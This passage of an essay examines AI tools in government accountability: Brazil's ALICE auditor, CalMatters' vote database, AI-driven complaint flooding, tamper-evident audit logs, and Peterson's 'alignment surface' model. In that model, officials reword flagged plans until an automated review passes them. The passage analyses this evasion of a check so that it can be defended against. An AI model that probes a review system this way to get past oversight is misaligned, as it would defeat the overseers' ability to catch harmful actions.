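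Auditors can tolerate many false alerts from a screening tool, because each one mainly wastes their time. DOGE's contract tool at Veterans Affairs also made a list for people to check, but a mistake they missed could end a contract that a hospital needed.

ALICE also depends on data from the bodies it checks. At first the government's purchasing website had a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated programs, and the CGU had to hire people to get past it. The ministry that runs the site later cooperated, but a government with something to hide might refuse.

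### Votes that nobody cast

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, runs a database called Digital Democracy. It covers what state lawmakers say in public hearings, how they vote and who gives them money. The records were already public, but the database lets reporters search them all in one place. AI "tip sheets" point reporters to unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest.

The best-known finding from the database was that California lawmakers kill bills without voting against them. A bill needs a set number of yes votes to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In one case, 22 senators from both parties co-authored a bill on fentanyl, and most of the more than 100 people who testified at a hearing supported it. Four Democrats on the committee did not vote, and the bill died without a recorded vote against it, according to CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving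 moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill*.

The bill's supporters could see that it had failed, but it took a count of every vote to show that not voting was routine. CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting* found that in 2025 the average Democrat voted "no" fewer than nine times in about 2,200 opportunities and missed close to 100 votes. The average Republican voted "no" more often but missed nearly 400.

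One new member, Robert Garcia, said a CalMatters story had persuaded him to vote no on bills he opposed instead of not voting. Most of his colleagues did not change, and at least 22 bills failed that year because so many lawmakers did not vote. The legislature also records a dodged vote and a sick day in the same way, a flaw in the data that better software cannot fix. Stephanie Nguyen, who missed 313 votes, said she was absent for three quarters of them.

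Reporters also need to check the tip sheets. The National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026) describes a wildfire bill that died in a committee whose members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill. A donation does not prove why someone voted a certain way, so a reporter still has to find people who know the reason.

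Digital Democracy works because legislatures debate and vote in public. A similar tool would find much less about a tax office or a police force, where most decisions leave no public transcript. Lawmakers can also restrict the records these tools use. CalMatters' *Democracy in the Dark* used Digital Democracy to identify about a dozen bills that would have reduced public access to meetings or information.

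### Legislators, judges and people who appeal

There is less evidence from legislatures and courts. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that a fifth of US state legislative staff used AI by the end of 2024. That year, in an insurance case about a trampoline, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A French model that summarises parliamentary amendments came from the executive and mainly helps civil servants prepare the government's responses. These uses may save time or improve a draft, but none of the examples shows a legislator or judge catching something the executive did wrong.

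Congress could get more from AI by combining the complaints it receives. One office may get only two or three letters about a faulty benefits system, but a language model given the letters to every office could show that hundreds described the same mistake. The 435 House offices would have to agree to share letters, and the people who wrote them would have to consent, because the letters often contain medical and financial details.

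Schneier and Sanders favour AI tools that each judge chooses independently, and worry about one company's product spreading throughout the courts. Another risk is that a model used by both judges and the agencies they review may make the same mistake for both.

People who deal with agencies have probably gained the most from AI so far. A Computer Weekly article estimated that an AI agent could research and submit an appeal over council tax, a British property tax, for about 12p. Many Australians paid Robodebt demands for money they did not owe. A chatbot could have explained why averaging their income was wrong and helped them write an appeal.

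### When everyone can complain

If AI makes appeals very easy to write, the offices that handle them may get more than they can read. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) identified 84 likely cases of such flooding in 11 countries. Nine in ten involved longer or more complex submissions, and 60 percent involved more submissions, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. One case in a German social court, which hears disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. In most of the 84 cases, people used a language model to write their submissions, then sent them in themselves. The researchers counted a case only if the public body or another credible source blamed AI, so their data can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

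The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that her office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, a rise of 54 percent, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by 19 percent, to 492. Those figures imply about 1,220 more complaints than in 2024 but only about 80 more inquiries. Either most of the additional complaints gave her little to investigate, or her staff had no time for more inquiries.

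In 17 percent of the flooding cases, governments responded by making it harder to complain, adding fees, identity checks or other obstacles. These are quick to introduce but mostly deter people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. The Scottish Information Commissioner (2026), who hears appeals over refused requests, has adopted a policy that lets him hold some cases back if machine-generated ones overload his office. Limiting each person's requests would be fairer than charging fees, but people would have to prove who they are, which could deter whistleblowers.

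The executive also has far more data and money than its overseers. But checking decisions can take much less work than making them. If an error affects one in 100 of an agency's million decisions, an auditor who reads 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding it. Random checks are much worse at finding targeted abuse. If the agency singled out 500 people, the same sample has only about a 14 percent chance of including any of them. An AI system could read all one million decisions and look for signs that the agency had treated some people differently, if the auditor could get the records.

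### Building oversight into government AI

Lawfare discusses whether government AI could be designed to help its overseers. The most practical approach is to keep logs that auditors can read. The system would record every instruction, the model version, the data it used and what it did. Each day the agency could send the Government Accountability Office (GAO) a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would come out differently if even one word of the log changed. GAO could later check the log against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had altered it, without storing the personal data in the log. GAO would still not see work that officials did on another system.

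The White House budget office could order agencies to keep such logs, but a later president could cancel the order. A lasting requirement needs a statute, and therefore either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Suppliers that now promise not to keep prompts would have to change their contracts. Auditors would also need enough staff to read the logs regularly. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) concludes that AI agents need continuous oversight, which a single approval before launch cannot provide.

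Lawfare also asks whether the AI could alert Congress by itself when it detects wrongdoing. Inspectors general set a precedent, since they already report to Congress as well as to their agencies. But if a system made a million decisions a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, Congress would get 100 false alarms a day. Presidents of either party would probably object to an AI in the executive branch that reported on it to Congress, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the courts might side with them. Congress would have to pass a law, perhaps over a veto, and decide who receives the alerts. If only the majority received them, a president whose party controlled Congress would have little to fear.

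A system that automatically obeyed congressional subpoenas would take away the president's chance to claim executive privilege, so he would almost certainly oppose it. He might accept a system that immediately found and preserved the documents, then held them until officials or a judge decided what Congress could see. Agencies could then no longer delay by saying they were still searching.

Automatic compliance would work best for precise court orders. If a judge told an agency to stop cutting off the benefits of people on a list, software could start blocking the cutoffs within minutes. Someone would still have to interpret an order to treat people "reasonably". Unlike law-following AI, such a system would leave the judge to decide what was illegal. The agency would have to connect its software to the courts and let it act before government lawyers had considered an appeal. Judges would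 have to write orders that software could apply, and the courts would need a secure way to prove that an order was genuine and to tell the agency if a higher court suspended it.

### Learning what passes

A check that works under one government may help the next one get around it. Peterson considers a system that reviews proposed actions and passes or flags them. If the system flags a plan, a new president's appointees can change the wording and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface". The more consistent the review, the more the appointees learn from each attempt.

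In one version of Peterson's model, each attempt has a probability *p* of both passing review and doing lasting damage to democratic limits. If officials make *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹᴺ. Suppose *p* is 1 percent (an invented figure). With 20 attempts at each of ten decision points, the chance is about 87 percent. Limiting officials to five attempts at each lowers it to about 39 percent. The formula assumes that the decision points are independent, but if agencies share software, an attempt that works in one may work in the others. Peterson thinks this could make large systems more dangerous than the model suggests.

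In Peterson's model, the first rules and records prevent a lot of blatant abuse. Later ones add less protection but still make the review easier for insiders to learn, so beyond some point more standardisation increases the risk. Reforms often combine uniform approval criteria, which help insiders who want to get around them, with records that let outsiders see what happened. Peterson would separate the two, because such records always help in his model. He recommends limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the reviewers from those who carry out the policy, and reversing harmful actions faster.

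The model is not based on data, and its result depends on its assumptions. Clearer rules can also leave a government fewer doubtful cases to exploit, and Peterson accepts that the danger could disappear if the number of such cases fell fast enough. He predicts that after a change of government, agencies that rely more on automated review will more often take actions that pass review but provoke public disputes. Researchers could test this by comparing agencies.

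ALICE may soon face this problem. The CGU plans to show ALICE's alerts to procurement officials so that they can correct tenders early, but a dishonest official could learn from the alerts how to avoid them. Brazil has some protection because the TCU, which works for Congress, has independently developed its own version of ALICE. An official who learned to get past the executive's version would still have to get past the TCU's, unless the TCU showed him its alerts too.
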